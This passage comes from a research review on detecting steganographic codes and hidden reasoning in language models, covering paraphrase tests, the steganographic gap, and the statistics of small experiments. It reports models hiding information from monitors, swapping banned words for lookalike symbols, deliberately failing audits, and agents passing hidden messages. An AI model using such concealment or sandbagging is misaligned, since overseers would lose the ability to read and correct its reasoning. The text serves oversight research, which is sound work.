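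Some of the changes were serious. The paraphraser turned annual expenses into monthly ones without changing the number, which made them twelve times as high. It also replaced exact amounts with vague phrases or left them out, and it rounded 12 years up to "a decade and a half".

Anwar and colleagues tested whether such changes affected decisions by paraphrasing 2,000 code-free summaries. They gave the new versions to their comparison reader, which had got 69% of the decisions right with the originals.

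| Summaries without a code | All decisions correct | Acceptances correct | Rejections correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Mild paraphrase | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Strong paraphrase | 66% | 74% | 59% |

Overall accuracy fell by only 3 points after strong paraphrasing, but correct rejections fell by 8 and correct acceptances rose by 3. Anwar and colleagues explain that vague wording hid high expenses and other reasons to reject an application. Anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed most of the damage.

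### Two readings of every result

If the copies trained on original and paraphrased reasoning do equally well, there may have been no code, or a code may have survived paraphrasing, so that both copies could have learned it. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code that the model needed or damaged ordinary reasoning.

In the training step, the base model may also fail to learn a real code from a limited number of examples, and the two copies will then be equally accurate even though the code exists. Conversely, paraphrases may be harder to learn from even if they contain the same information. Roger tried to limit this problem by asking for paraphrases in common formats and ordinary English.

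A capable paraphraser can also translate a code into plain language. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite reasoning on the coin task so that a reader who didn't know the code words could use it. They penalised the paraphraser if the original model's answer changed. The rewritten reasoning helped the uninformed reader much more than the original reasoning had, and it remained as useful to the original model. With such a paraphraser, paraphrase-and-distil might show no gap even if the original model had relied on its code, because the second copy would learn the same steps in readable form.

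As with decoders, a planted code is the most useful control for a result that shows no gap. The experimenter has to run the whole test on it, including training new models. If the planted code produces a gap and the suspected one doesn't, the result is evidence against codes of that kind. The control needs codes in the formatting, the wording and the meaning, since detecting one kind is little evidence that the test would detect the others.

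Planted codes can also replace Roger's guess of 20% with a measurement. For a one-bit payload that the decoder at first reads perfectly, an approximate measure is

share removed = (100% − accuracy after paraphrasing) / 50%.

For the wording code that fell to 84% after mild paraphrasing, the share is 32%, so a gap of 1.4 points would limit the code's contribution to about 4 points. For the formatting code that fell to 96%, the share is 8% and the limit is about 18 points. For the meaning codes, the share is zero, so the gap sets no limit. These numbers only illustrate the calculation, because they combine loan summaries with mathematics, and decoding accuracy need not fall in proportion to a code's usefulness.

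If performance does fall, paraphrased text without a code shows how much of the loss comes from damage:

unexplained drop = drop on suspect text − drop on text without a code.

Suppose strong paraphrasing reduces correct rejections by 10 points on suspect loan summaries. It reduced them by 8 points on summaries without a code, so a code could explain only the other 2 points. The comparison text must resemble the suspect text in length, style and difficulty. Such text is easy to produce in an artificial experiment but much harder to find for a real model's reasoning, because nobody can certify that any of that reasoning is free of codes. One option is to use reasoning from before the training pressure began, though its style may differ.

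Anwar and colleagues measured what paraphrasing did to the summaries but did not train new models on the paraphrases, so their conclusion that the full test is unreliable rests partly on an argument about what those models would learn. They also planted the codes themselves. A code that emerges in reinforcement learning may be easier to destroy, though it might combine several kinds of signal.

The setting was also synthetic, and loan summaries leave a writer unusually free to choose which facts to mention and how to present them. Anwar and colleagues accept that mathematical reasoning probably offers fewer such choices, so Anthropic's results are somewhat more reassuring than the loan experiment alone would suggest. But mathematical reasoning still offers some choices, and even which method to try first could carry information.

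## Comparing readers who know the code with readers who do not

A paraphrase test compares how much the original and reworded versions of a message help the same reader. Anwar and colleagues instead propose giving the same text to the receiver and to a reader who doesn't know the code, and comparing how much it helps each of them. The text isn't reworded, so damaged content can't cause a difference between the two. But the readers may differ in ways other than knowing the code, and this causes most of the method's errors.

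### What a message is worth to a reader

The auditor picks a question with a known answer, such as the final side of the coin, and a rule for scoring replies. Each reader answers the question both with and without the message. The difference is its gain:

gain = best score with the message − best score without it.

"Best" refers to the most successful reader in a class V, for example one language model under every prompt that an auditor might try. If x is the question, z the message, y the right answer and u the score, then

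gain = (max over d in V of the average of u(y, d[x,z])) − (max over d in V of the average of u(y, d[x])).

Anwar and colleagues call this quantity generalised V-information. It equals ordinary V-information when u is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer. They mostly use accuracy instead, because different models' probabilities are hard to compare and overseers usually care about whether answers are right.

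The steganographic gap compares the two gains:

gap = receiver's gain − uninformed reader's gain,

normalised gap = 1 − (uninformed reader's gain / receiver's gain).

A normalised gap of 1 means that the message helped the receiver but not the uninformed reader. A gap of 0 means that it helped both equally, and a negative gap means that it helped the uninformed reader more.

The question can differ from the sender's task. For example, a model may write its reasoning while solving a programming problem, and the auditor may then ask whether that reasoning reveals a hidden backdoor.

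In most of their experiments with Qwen models, Anwar and colleagues sampled five messages per problem and ten answers per message. If a message lowered a reader's score, they used the reader's score without the message, since the best reader would have ignored it. This rule keeps gains from going below zero, so chance can only raise the estimated gain from a worthless message.

The method works only if the auditor can show the message to other readers, score their replies safely and see the effect straight away. A payload that matters only weeks later would leave no gap between the scores of readers who know the code and those who do not.

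### Sharing part of a code

Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on the coin task. One reasoned in plain words, another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. The prompts supplied the code words, so the codes were planted. Each version then read the others' messages.

| Receiver's code | What the other reader knows | Receiver's gain | Other reader's gain | Normalised gap |
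|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four words | None of them | 0.52 | about 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Four words | Two of them | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Two words | Neither of them | 0.50 | about 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Plain words | The same plain words | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

In the second row, the gap is 0.52 − 0.37 = 0.15, and the normalised gap is 1 − 0.37/0.52 = 0.29. The reader that knew two of the four words therefore got about 71% of the receiver's benefit. The gains marked "about" follow from the published ratios.

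The number of unknown words doesn't predict the gap. The readers in the second and third rows both lacked two words, but their normalised gaps were 0.29 and 0.70. A reader that knows half of a code can probably work out some of the rest. If the model had used all four words equally often and the reader had relied only on the last word of each message, the reader would have known the answer half the time and guessed otherwise, for a gain of 0.25. Its actual gain of 0.37 suggests that it inferred some meanings from context, or that the model preferred the familiar words. Anwar and colleagues conclude that an auditor should measure what a reader can do with a message rather than estimate it from what the reader knows.

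The receiver's gain of 0.52 is slightly too high to be correct. A reader who always names the more common side is right at least half the time, so the best score without a message is at least 0.50, and no message can add more than 0.50. The model must have scored a little below 0.50 without the message. The error hardly matters here, but it shows that a prompted model only approximates the best reader in its class.

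### Ciphers of increasing strength

Anwar and colleagues used a simple letter-substitution cipher to check that the gap grows as a message becomes harder to read. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote ordinary reasoning and then served as both readers. It read the original as the receiver, and as the uninformed reader it read a version in which each word had a given chance of being in cipher. The cipher leaves digits unchanged, so the model first rewrote all numbers as words.

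The table gives the normalised gap, calculated from the published gains.

| Words in cipher | Coin task | School mathematics | Harder multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With no cipher, the gap was close to zero on all three tasks. The coin task tolerated the most damage, perhaps because its messages repeat the same few words and the last state is enough to answer the question.

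In these results, the measure responds to illegibility as expected. The receiver never had to read the cipher, so the results are not evidence that any model can reason in it.

The full cipher's results on the school mathematics problems also show why the scoring rule is necessary. The reader was right 32% of the time without the message and 28% with it. Without the rule, the reader's gain would have been negative and the normalised gap would have been 1.08, which would wrongly imply that the receiver had more than all of the benefit.

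### The same text under two questions

Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment without turning the numbers into words. They asked two questions about the same reasoning: the original problem, and whether the text mentioned that the model was being tested. To make the second question answerable, they had inserted a sentence such as "I am in evaluation mode" into a random half of the texts.

With every word in cipher, the results for school mathematics were:

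| Question | Receiver's accuracy | Uninformed reader's accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the answer to the problem? | 91% | 90% | 0.01 |
| Does the text mention a test? | 95% | 50% | 0.45 |

The reader that did not know the code could work out the answer from the digits, but it could only guess whether the model had mentioned a test. On the multiple-choice questions, the gap between this reader and the one that knew the code was 0.03 for the answer and 0.37 for the mention of a test.

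An auditor who asked only for the answer would have found almost no gap between the two groups of readers, even though the text was unreadable apart from its numbers. A gap near zero is therefore evidence only about the question asked. For a monitor, the better question is usually one whose answer the model has a reason to hide, but the auditor needs messages for which that answer is already known. In this experiment, the answers were known because the sentences had been inserted.

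### When the code is open to everyone

The loan model trained by reinforcement learning encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, but it could read them no better than the untrained model could. Anwar and colleagues report these gains:

| Question | Trained model's gain | Untrained model's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the applicant's nationality? | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
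| What was the loan decision? | 0.11 | about 0.22 | −1.00 |

Because the tone carried the decision openly, Anwar and colleagues don't call the summaries steganographic, although the model did learn a code.

With the summary, both models were right about 88% of the time. Subtracting each model's gain gives its accuracy without the summary, which is about 77% for the trained model and 66% for the untrained one. The normalised gap is −1.00 because the trained model started higher and so gained less, not because the summary contained something only the untrained model could read. The trained model's 77% is also above the 70% that the income rule achieves, so it may have found other clues in the application.

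The normalised gap exaggerates this 11-point difference because it divides by the receiver's gain, which is only 0.11. If the receiver had gained 0.50, the same difference would give a normalised gap of −0.22. Sampling error also matters when the gain is this small. If the other reader's gain stayed at 0.22, a receiver's gain of 0.08 would give −1.75, and a gain of 0.14 would give −0.57. For the nationality question, the formula divides zero by zero, so the 0.00 in the table is a convention. An auditor should report both gains and the plain gap next to any normalised gap, and should not use the normalised gap when the receiver's gain is close to zero.

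The result also describes only one stage of training. Anwar and colleagues first rewarded the tone directly for 1,000 steps, because their small model didn't find it on its own, and then trained for 2,000 more on the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues, who designed the original experiment in 2025, had found that a model starts with an open code based on tone and moves much later in training to a private one, which produced a positive gap. Anwar and colleagues couldn't train long enough to see this, because further training was unstable. An auditor who finds no gap at an early checkpoint would need to measure again later.

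Even an open tone can count as hidden information, depending partly on what the comparison reader has learned to look for. One of the six planted loan codes was a favourable or unfavourable slant in the description of the applicant's education and job. The uninformed reader had learned to make decisions from 1,500 ordinary summaries, where only the finances were informative. It got 72% of the decisions right and the receiver got all of them right, a gap of 0.28. This reader had apparently learned to go by the finances, while the untrained model in the other experiment followed the tone.

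### When a gap appears without a code

A weak reader can produce a gap even when nothing is hidden. Anwar and colleagues prove this with a small example. The right answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the message is that answer plus normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A receiver that answers 1 whenever the message is above 0.5 is right 69% of the time. A reader that can only answer 1 is right half the time. The gap is 0.19 and the normalised gap is 1, its highest value, although the message contains no code.

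Anwar and colleagues argue that such a result correctly shows that the reader is an unsuitable monitor. That helps someone choosing a monitor, but not an auditor who wants to know whether the sender has a code.

A capable reader can also fail because the text looks unfamiliar. On the planted loan code that used capital or lower-case headings, the uninformed reader should have scored close to 68%, its accuracy on ordinary summaries, but it scored 47.8%. It had learned from short lists, and when given the long, cautious coded summaries, it defaulted to accepting applicants regardless of their finances. When Anwar and colleagues had it restate each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65.2%. This reduced the gap between the informed and uninformed readers from 0.52 to 0.35, so about a third of the original gap was unrelated to the code.

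The same remedy failed for a code that gave Welsh applicants a sceptical report with invented risks, such as a missing credit history. The reader's accuracy stayed near 50%. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the larger gap is real here, because the invented risks mislead anyone who doesn't know to ignore them. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the data, in which Welsh applicants were always rejected, so the invented risks should have pushed the reader towards the right decision. The unfamiliar style may still be part of the explanation.

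Refusals have a similar effect. Anwar and colleagues asked several models to find the secret backdoor input in the ciphered reasoning of a GPT-4.1 model they had fine-tuned. These are the results, in percentage points, with GPT-5 as the uninformed reader.

| Training examples | Receiver's gain | GPT-5's gain | Gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 0.32 |
| 3,000 | 81.4 | 42.1 | 39.3 | 0.48 |
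| 4,000 | 88.5 | 44.5 | 43.9 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 86.7 | 30.3 | 56.3 | 0.65 |
| 6,000 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 23.5 | 1.00 |

GPT-5 often returned an empty reply to text in cipher. Anwar and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it decline. An ordinary GPT-4.1, which did reply, recovered most of the secrets in the middle three rows, with normalised gaps of only 0.08 to 0.10. The cipher was therefore much easier to read than the comparison with GPT-5 suggests. An auditor should count empty replies and refusals separately, or use a reader that answers.

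Anwar and colleagues' conclusion that the gap grows steadily with training holds for GPT-5's normalised gap but not for its plain gap, which fell by more than half in the last row because the receiver itself could recover only 23.5% of the secrets. All the published rates for that row fit a sample of 17 messages scored five times each, so the normalised gap of 1.00 may rest on four secrets that the receiver found and GPT-5 didn't.

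The most direct control is to run the same two readers on messages without a code, in the same style and on the same question. If the readers also show a gap on these messages, the auditor can subtract it. Training the uninformed reader on such messages may also help it with unfamiliar text. That reader must not train on coded messages with their answers, because it would then learn the code, and that alone would close the gap.

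### When a code leaves no gap

The opposite mistake is to underestimate the receiver. The receiver may use a code fluently in its normal work but fail to read it under an audit prompt, as the trained loan model did with nationality. Anwar and colleagues suggest taking the best of several attempts, or fine-tuning, to estimate each reader's ability more accurately.

A model could also fail the audit on purpose. Suppose a receiver could gain 0.52 from its messages on the coin task and an uninformed reader could gain 0.04. If the receiver deliberately gave enough wrong answers to keep its own gain to 0.04, the measured gap would be zero. Anwar and colleagues consider this a serious weakness because models are getting better at recognising tests. If the audit question is the same as the original task, an auditor can at least compare the scores. A model that normally solves 98% of the coin problems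 but only 54% when it rereads its own working is either misunderstanding the audit or hiding something. The auditor can't make this comparison for questions that the model never answers in its normal work.

When the uninformed reader is weak, the comparison can miss a real code as well as suggest one that isn't there. In the cipher experiment, Anwar and colleagues also tried the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the reader, with these results on school mathematics.

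| Words in cipher | Receiver, without → with message | Small reader, without → with message | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% → 91% | 15% → 93% | −0.19 |
| 20% | 32% → 91% | 15% → 79% | −0.06 |
| 30% | 32% → 91% | 15% → 70% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 32% → 91% | 15% → 49% | 0.25 |

The small reader could solve few of the problems alone, so it had more to gain from a worked solution than the receiver. When a fifth of the words were in cipher, its accuracy had fallen by 14 points, but the gap was still negative. Reporting all four accuracies would have shown this loss, which the gap hid. Choosing a reader that scores the same as the receiver when neither has the message would avoid the problem.

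### Hidden information that the measure cannot see

The failures above come from imperfect measurements. Anwar and colleagues also prove two theorems about cases where hidden information leaves the gap at exactly zero even with perfect measurements. Both theorems assume that the two readers are equally good at everything except reading the code.

The theorem on missing context shows that a payload can be useless during the audit and useful afterwards, because it has to be combined with something the auditor left out. The proof uses the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. The one-time pad uses the same rule. Let Y be the answer to the auditor's question, for example whether a program contains a backdoor. Let W be an unrelated random bit, such as whether a certain setting is on in the system where the receiver will work. The payload S is the exclusive-or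 of Y and W.

| Y | W | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A receiver that decodes S = 1 but doesn't know W learns nothing about Y, because the second and third rows are equally likely. Neither it nor the uninformed reader gains anything from the payload. Once the receiver also knows W, only one row is left, so it knows Y for certain. The uninformed reader still can't decode S. If that reader can reach 60% accuracy with W and the readable part of the message, the accuracy gap between the two rises from 0 to 0.40.

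The zero doesn't depend on how well the sender hides S, because without W, even a plainly visible S wouldn't help either reader answer the question. An audit should therefore resemble deployment as closely as possible, including its files, tools and web access. W could also be the model's belief about whether it is being tested, which is especially hard to reproduce in an audit.

The theorem on finite lists shows that no fixed set of questions is enough to detect all hidden information. A sender can always hide a random bit unrelated to the auditor's questions. Decoding the bit doesn't improve the receiver's answers, so the gap is zero on every question. A new question about the bit would give a gap of 0.50, because the receiver would always be right and the uninformed reader would be right half the time by guessing. For example, a watermark is harmless hidden information that an audit about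 backdoors won't detect.

The proof also shows that a payload with a gap of zero on every question in the list can't help the receiver with any of them beyond what the readable text already provides. Adding questions therefore shrinks the set of payloads that can go undetected in this way. The bit in the proof is also unrelated to the prompt, so it poorly represents a chain of thought under a training penalty, where the model hides steps that it needs for its answer. Asking for that answer is a good way to look for those hidden steps.

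### Cachin's test of indistinguishability

The traditional theory of steganography asks whether an observer could notice that a text contains a code. Christian Cachin gave this question a precise form in 1998. As *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates the definition, let C be the distribution of innocent texts and S the distribution of texts with a hidden message. The system is ε-secure if

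KL(C, S) < ε,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is perfectly secure if the divergence is zero, which means that the two distributions are identical and no test on the text can tell them apart. Perfectly secure codes can still carry information, because a sender can use a secret message to make choices that would otherwise be random.

According to *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Cachin used a weaker condition for long sequences, which requires the divergence divided by the length of the text to approach zero as the text gets longer. The total divergence can still grow, so a code that meets this condition may become noticeable in a long enough text.

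Anwar and colleagues show that their measure includes this kind of test as a special case. The auditor's question is then whether a text contains a code, and half of the texts do. Without seeing the text, both readers are right half the time. Anwar and colleagues assume that the receiver recognises every coded text, so its gain from seeing the text is 0.50. They give the uninformed reader unlimited computing power and both distributions, so only the overlap between the distributions limits its performance.

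The relevant measure of overlap is the total variation distance, TV. To calculate it, add up the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each possible text, then halve the sum. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no text in common. The best possible test is right (1 + TV)/2 of the time, so the uninformed reader's gain is TV/2 and

normalised gap = 1 − (TV/2)/(1/2) = 1 − TV.

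Suppose that 50% of innocent texts and 70% of coded texts open with "So", with no other difference between them. The total variation distance (TV) is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. The uninformed reader's best strategy is to call a text coded if it opens with "So", which is right 60% of the time. This reader gains 0.10 over chance, the receiver gains 0.50, and the normalised gap is 0.8.

An upper bound on the divergence also gives a lower bound on the gap. If a system is ε-secure, with ε in nats, the normalised gap is at least 1 − √(ε/2). In the example, the divergence of the coded texts from the innocent ones is 0.082 nats, which guarantees a gap of at least 0.797, just below the actual 0.8.

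The gap on the detection question can be very different from the gap on a question about content. A page of obvious cipher has a TV close to 1, so anyone can see that something is odd, and the gap on the detection question is close to 0. If only the receiver can read the cipher, the gap on its content is close to 1. Asking both questions would separate what Schulz and colleagues call encoded reasoning from what they call steganographic reasoning.

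| Message | Normalised gap on "is there a code?" | Normalised gap on the content |
|---|---|---|
| Illegible but unconcealed code | Close to 0 | Close to 1 |
| Concealed code | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Noticeable code that any capable reader can use | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

The content question needs no innocent texts, and it can reveal even a perfectly secure code if the payload helps the receiver to answer. The detection question is also feasible in a small experiment, because the experimenter can train a second copy of the model without the penalty and compare its messages with the suspect ones. The two sets must match in topic and length, or the reader may tell them apart without noticing any code.

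## What small experiments can and cannot show

In a small experiment, the researcher can choose the payload, teach the code and check every decoded value against the right answer. These conveniences also distort the measures, usually in a predictable direction.

| Feature of the experiment | What it tends to overstate | What it tends to understate |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter plants the code | How easily a code would arise | How much a code tuned by training could withstand |
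| The payload is one or two bits | How well hidden information survives rewriting | How many bits the channel could carry |
| The monitor matches fixed strings | How well the code is concealed | How hard to read a code could become |
| One hidden fact decides the answer | How much each hidden bit helps | How many bits a useful code needs |
| The researcher reports only successful runs | How reliably models learn the code | How much training the code takes |

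### Simplified codes, payloads and monitors

Even when an experimenter plants a code, so that the model doesn't have to find one, the model may not use it. In 706 of the 7,200 texts that Tailor and colleagues collected, a program could reconstruct the hidden message only from patterns of word lengths or first letters that the encoding instructions had not specified. The program's original checks found the message in 49.4% of GPT-5.4-mini's texts and 42.8% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's. When the researchers added checks for six such patterns, the figures rose to 49.8% and 71.0%, moving Gemini from last place to first. An experimenter who looks only for the planted code may therefore underestimate how much hidden information a text carries.

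A very small payload can survive rewriting because the writer has room to repeat it. Suppose a one-bit payload appears in 11 places, and each copy has a 70% chance of keeping the right value after paraphrasing, independently of the others. A decoder that takes the majority value will recover the bit 92% of the time. If the 11 places carry 11 different bits instead, all of them survive only 2% of the time, and the message conveys about 1.3 bits of information in total. The fact that one-bit loan codes survived strong paraphrasing is therefore weak evidence that a longer payload would.

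String-matching monitors are easy to evade. In the multiplication task, Skaf and colleagues first banned only the ordinary asterisk, then a handful of words and symbols, and finally about 70 synonyms. The model switched to "times", then to a raised dot, and then to a Unicode character that looks almost the same as an asterisk. The monitor flagged nothing, but anyone reading the text would have recognised a multiplication sign. Training against such a monitor also doesn't reward the model for using codes that better readers would miss, so training against a capable monitor might produce codes that are much harder to read.

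In a third experiment, Skaf and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about what characters in a story know or believe. They penalized it for using certain characters' names. Over ten training runs, the model learned to avoid those names, as well as names that had not appeared in training, and to replace them with nicknames, initials, Chinese script and odd punctuation. Its accuracy fell when the names first disappeared and recovered as the substitutes spread, which suggests that it needed some way to tell the characters apart.

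This evidence is weaker than that from the coin task. The researchers judged by hand which texts contained an encoded name, and one of their categories is unintelligible syllables in place of names. They report a prefilling test for the coin letters but none for the names, so some of these syllables may be damaged text that the model did not use.

An early version of the experiment also introduced part of a code by accident. The prompt asked for the final answer in lower case, and the model began to write the characters' names in lower case too, so the string search missed them. Skaf and colleagues removed the formatting instruction from later prompts.

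Tasks built around one hidden fact make a small code look very useful. In Roger and Greenblatt's experiment, one bit about the user's politics could raise accuracy from 50% to 100% if both sides are equally common.

### Runs that failed

Roger and Greenblatt fine-tuned a model on their code six times, and in two of the six runs it did not learn to use the code accurately. The training examples supplied the code, so the model did not have to invent it. The published accuracy is an average over all six runs, so it understates what the successful models could do but is a fair estimate of what the training method achieves.

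In the coin task, where the model had to find a code by itself, one of three runs succeeded. The 95% interval for that success rate is 1% to 91%. For four successes in six runs, the interval is 22% to 96%, so both rates are very uncertain.

The failed coin runs are informative because Skaf and colleagues had worked hard to make them succeed. They let the model learn the task before introducing any penalty, adjusted the training to keep its wording varied, and gave each of the three final runs six hours. They then added artificial answers that already earned a high reward, and the model learned faster as the share of these answers in each training batch rose from 0 to 10%. They regard this as weak but promising evidence that the main obstacle was discovering a code.

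The tests of load-bearing use apply only to models that learned the code. The forced-letter test shows that a coin code *can* be load-bearing, and the failed runs provide some evidence about how often training would produce one. A paper that omitted the failed runs would have the same prefilling result but would give a very different impression of the risk.

Whether a run counts as a failure also depends on when the experimenter stops training. The Qwen model that mastered a hidden running total soon after step 9,500 would have been recorded as a failure at step 9,000.

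### What concealed reasoning costs to learn

Schulz and colleagues trained models on answers that already contained a correct code, so the models did not have to discover one. They counted the steps until a model recorded 95% of the values correctly, both for concealed messaging and for concealed reasoning, where the model also had to compute the values. The percentages show the final accuracy of models that did not reach 95%.

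| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 (20 times) | 700 | Not by 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 (9.7 times) | 500 | 2,300 (4.6 times) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 (2.4 times) |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 (2.7 times) | 300 | 900 (3.0 times) |
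| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 (50%) |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 (36%) | – | – |

Models that learned concealed reasoning needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps to learn it as they needed for concealed messaging. No model needed more than 200 steps to learn to reason in an obvious code. At least with these codes, learning to conceal and calculate together is therefore much harder than learning to do either alone.

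The range of 2.4 to 20 covers only the six successes. In three of the five failures, the model had trained for about ten times as long as messaging required, so the range probably understates the training typically needed. The other two failures were stopped at twice the messaging budget, when several of the successes would also have looked like failures.

Qwen may have scored 40% on the shell game without calculating anything, since guessing from the rules alone gets 42% of the nine positions right on average if the two moves are equally likely.

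When the hidden record was in the knapsack answers, learning took far fewer training steps. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had mastered messaging by the first check, at step 25. Its accuracy on concealed reasoning was 48% at that check and 99% at step 50. Because messaging might have taken anything from 1 to 25 steps, the ratio of steps for concealed reasoning to steps for messaging could be barely above 1 or much higher. A more precise figure would require more frequent checks.

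Schulz and colleagues also trained models on the knapsack task with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the final hidden answer. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stayed at chance. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% within 30 steps and learned to record the intermediate values correctly, although these earned no reward. The model learned to use the code but did not invent it, because the prompt supplied it. A failure in a small model is therefore weak evidence about a large one.

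Schulz and colleagues present their results as an upper bound on what these models can learn, since they taught the behaviour directly and used simple hidden tasks. But they acknowledge that their codes may have been unusually hard to learn, and that they tested the leading models only by prompting because they could not afford larger training runs.

### A hidden message between two agents

Later papers often cite *Hidden in Plain Text*, published by Mathew and colleagues in 2024, as evidence that two agents can develop a hidden code under training pressure. According to *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026), the code emerged from badly specified rewards and could survive paraphrasing. Mathew and colleagues used one method that changed the model's weights by reinforcement learning and another that relied on feedback in the prompt.

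The agents hid information that the sender already had, so the sender did not have to compute anything in the code. Schulz and colleagues therefore classify the result as concealed messaging. Given the learning demands described above, such a result is much weaker evidence for concealed reasoning than it may appear.

Tailor and colleagues describe the score as end-to-end recovery, meaning a trial succeeds when the receiver's output matches the information the sender had to hide. Mathew and colleagues tested whether the intended receiver could decode the messages, whether a monitor could detect them and whether they survived countermeasures such as rewriting. They could not have measured the steganographic gap, because Anwar and colleagues introduced it later, in 2026.

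A recovery score alone doesn't measure the hidden information in bits or show that the receiver would follow a changed message. It also doesn't distinguish the sender's failures from the receiver's, as Tailor and colleagues showed with 72 texts known to contain a message. With ordinary instructions, Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered 5 of the messages and GPT-5.4-mini recovered 16. After the researchers explained how to extract the hidden symbols, the scores rose to 57 and 30. When they supplied the correct symbols, GPT-5.4-mini reconstructed all 72 messages.

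The same problem makes a fall in recovery hard to interpret in tests of countermeasures. If recovery stays high after paraphrasing, the information must still be in the text, unless the receiver can guess it or get it elsewhere. Mathew and colleagues report that the hidden information survived paraphrasing, which is therefore the more informative part of their result.

### A small gain that was probably not a code

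Zolkowski and colleagues found a gain of about 3.5 points in GPT-4.5, using sequences of 3, 5, 8 and 12 moves with 300 trials at each length. The gain was nearly the same whether the code used first letters or word counts. With first letters, it was largest on short sequences. The researchers interpreted the gain as an early sign of steganographic reasoning.

If the 1,200 trials in each condition were independent, a 3.5-point gain gives p = 0.05, so the original evidence was borderline even without the doubts about the baseline. In the replication by Schulz and colleagues, the largest gains from the first-letter instructions were about 12 points for Qwen3-235B and 8.5 for GPT-5-nano.

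Compared with the matched baseline, which included the fuller explanation of the task, the word-count code did not improve any model's accuracy. The first-letter code still raised accuracy by 4.7 points for Qwen3-235B and 4.4 for GPT-5-nano. In four other models, trying to encode lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 9.8 points.

The first round involved 56 comparisons, so Schulz and colleagues retested the two successful models with about 1,000 trials at each length. The overall gains held up, at 5.3 points for Qwen3-235B and 3.7 for GPT-5-nano (p < 0.001 for both), but the results for individual lengths did not. GPT-5-nano's gain on five-move sequences fell from 11.7 points to 7.0, and its loss of 3.0 points on twelve-move sequences became a gain of 1.1.

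GPT-5-nano's gain shrank on longer sequences, as GPT-4.5's had, but Qwen3-235B's grew from 2.9 points at three moves to 8.3 at twelve. Qwen3-235B's first letters contained no record of the states, although a growing gain is what one would expect from a model that relies on a written record. It wrote about 4.5 sentences with a relevant first letter whether it had 3 states to record or 12.

Schulz and colleagues also checked whether replies with a more accurate record were more likely to end in the right answer. They found no relationship, but the estimate for Qwen3-235B was imprecise (0.05, 95% interval −0.30 to 0.41), so the failure to decode the record is the stronger evidence.

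Because it could not include GPT-4.5 itself, the replication makes a hidden code an unlikely explanation of the original gain without ruling it out.

### How many trials an experiment needs

Detecting a difference of a few points takes more trials than many small experiments run. Suppose that accuracy is 45% without a message and 51% with a coded one. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level, the number of trials in each condition is about

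n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.51 × 0.49) / 0.06² ≈ 1,080.

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The same formula gives about 2,470 trials per condition for the 3.5-point difference in GPT-4.5, roughly twice as many as Zolkowski and colleagues ran. With 50 trials per condition and a baseline of 45%, an experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more.

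Using the same questions in both conditions, with McNemar's test, can reduce the number considerably. The approximate number of questions is

n ≈ 7.84 × (share of questions with different results) / (difference in accuracy)².

If the model gets 11% of the questions right only with the code and 5% right only without it, its results differ on 16% of the questions and its accuracy is 6 points higher with the code. Detecting that difference takes about 350 questions. If the results in the two conditions are unrelated, they will differ on about half of the questions, and pairing will barely reduce the number of questions needed.

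These formulas count independent questions. Ten answers to each of 100 questions are not equivalent to one answer to each of 1,000 questions, because some questions are harder than others. The experimenter should average the ten answers to each question before comparing the conditions.

### Differences between training runs

More test questions make the estimate for one trained model more precise, but they cannot show what another training run would produce. With R runs and n questions per run, the standard error of the average accuracy is roughly

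√(s²/R + p(1 − p)/(Rn)),

where s is the standard deviation between runs and p is the average accuracy. With three runs, 1,000 questions each, an accuracy of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, the standard error is 8.7 points. Increasing the questions to 10,000 per run leaves it at 8.7. Increasing the runs to 12 halves it.

Claims about a training method need several runs in every condition, including the control. If four coded runs succeed and two fail, the average may describe none of them well, so the report should include the result of each run. Roger and Greenblatt tested the difference in accuracy across their six runs and found it significant despite the two failures. Schulz and colleagues give the accuracies of their training runs without margins of error, so a difference such as 2.7 versus 3.0 times as many steps means little.

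### Trying many decoders

An experimenter who doesn't know the code will usually try several decoders. If none of 20 independent decoders can really read the payload, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

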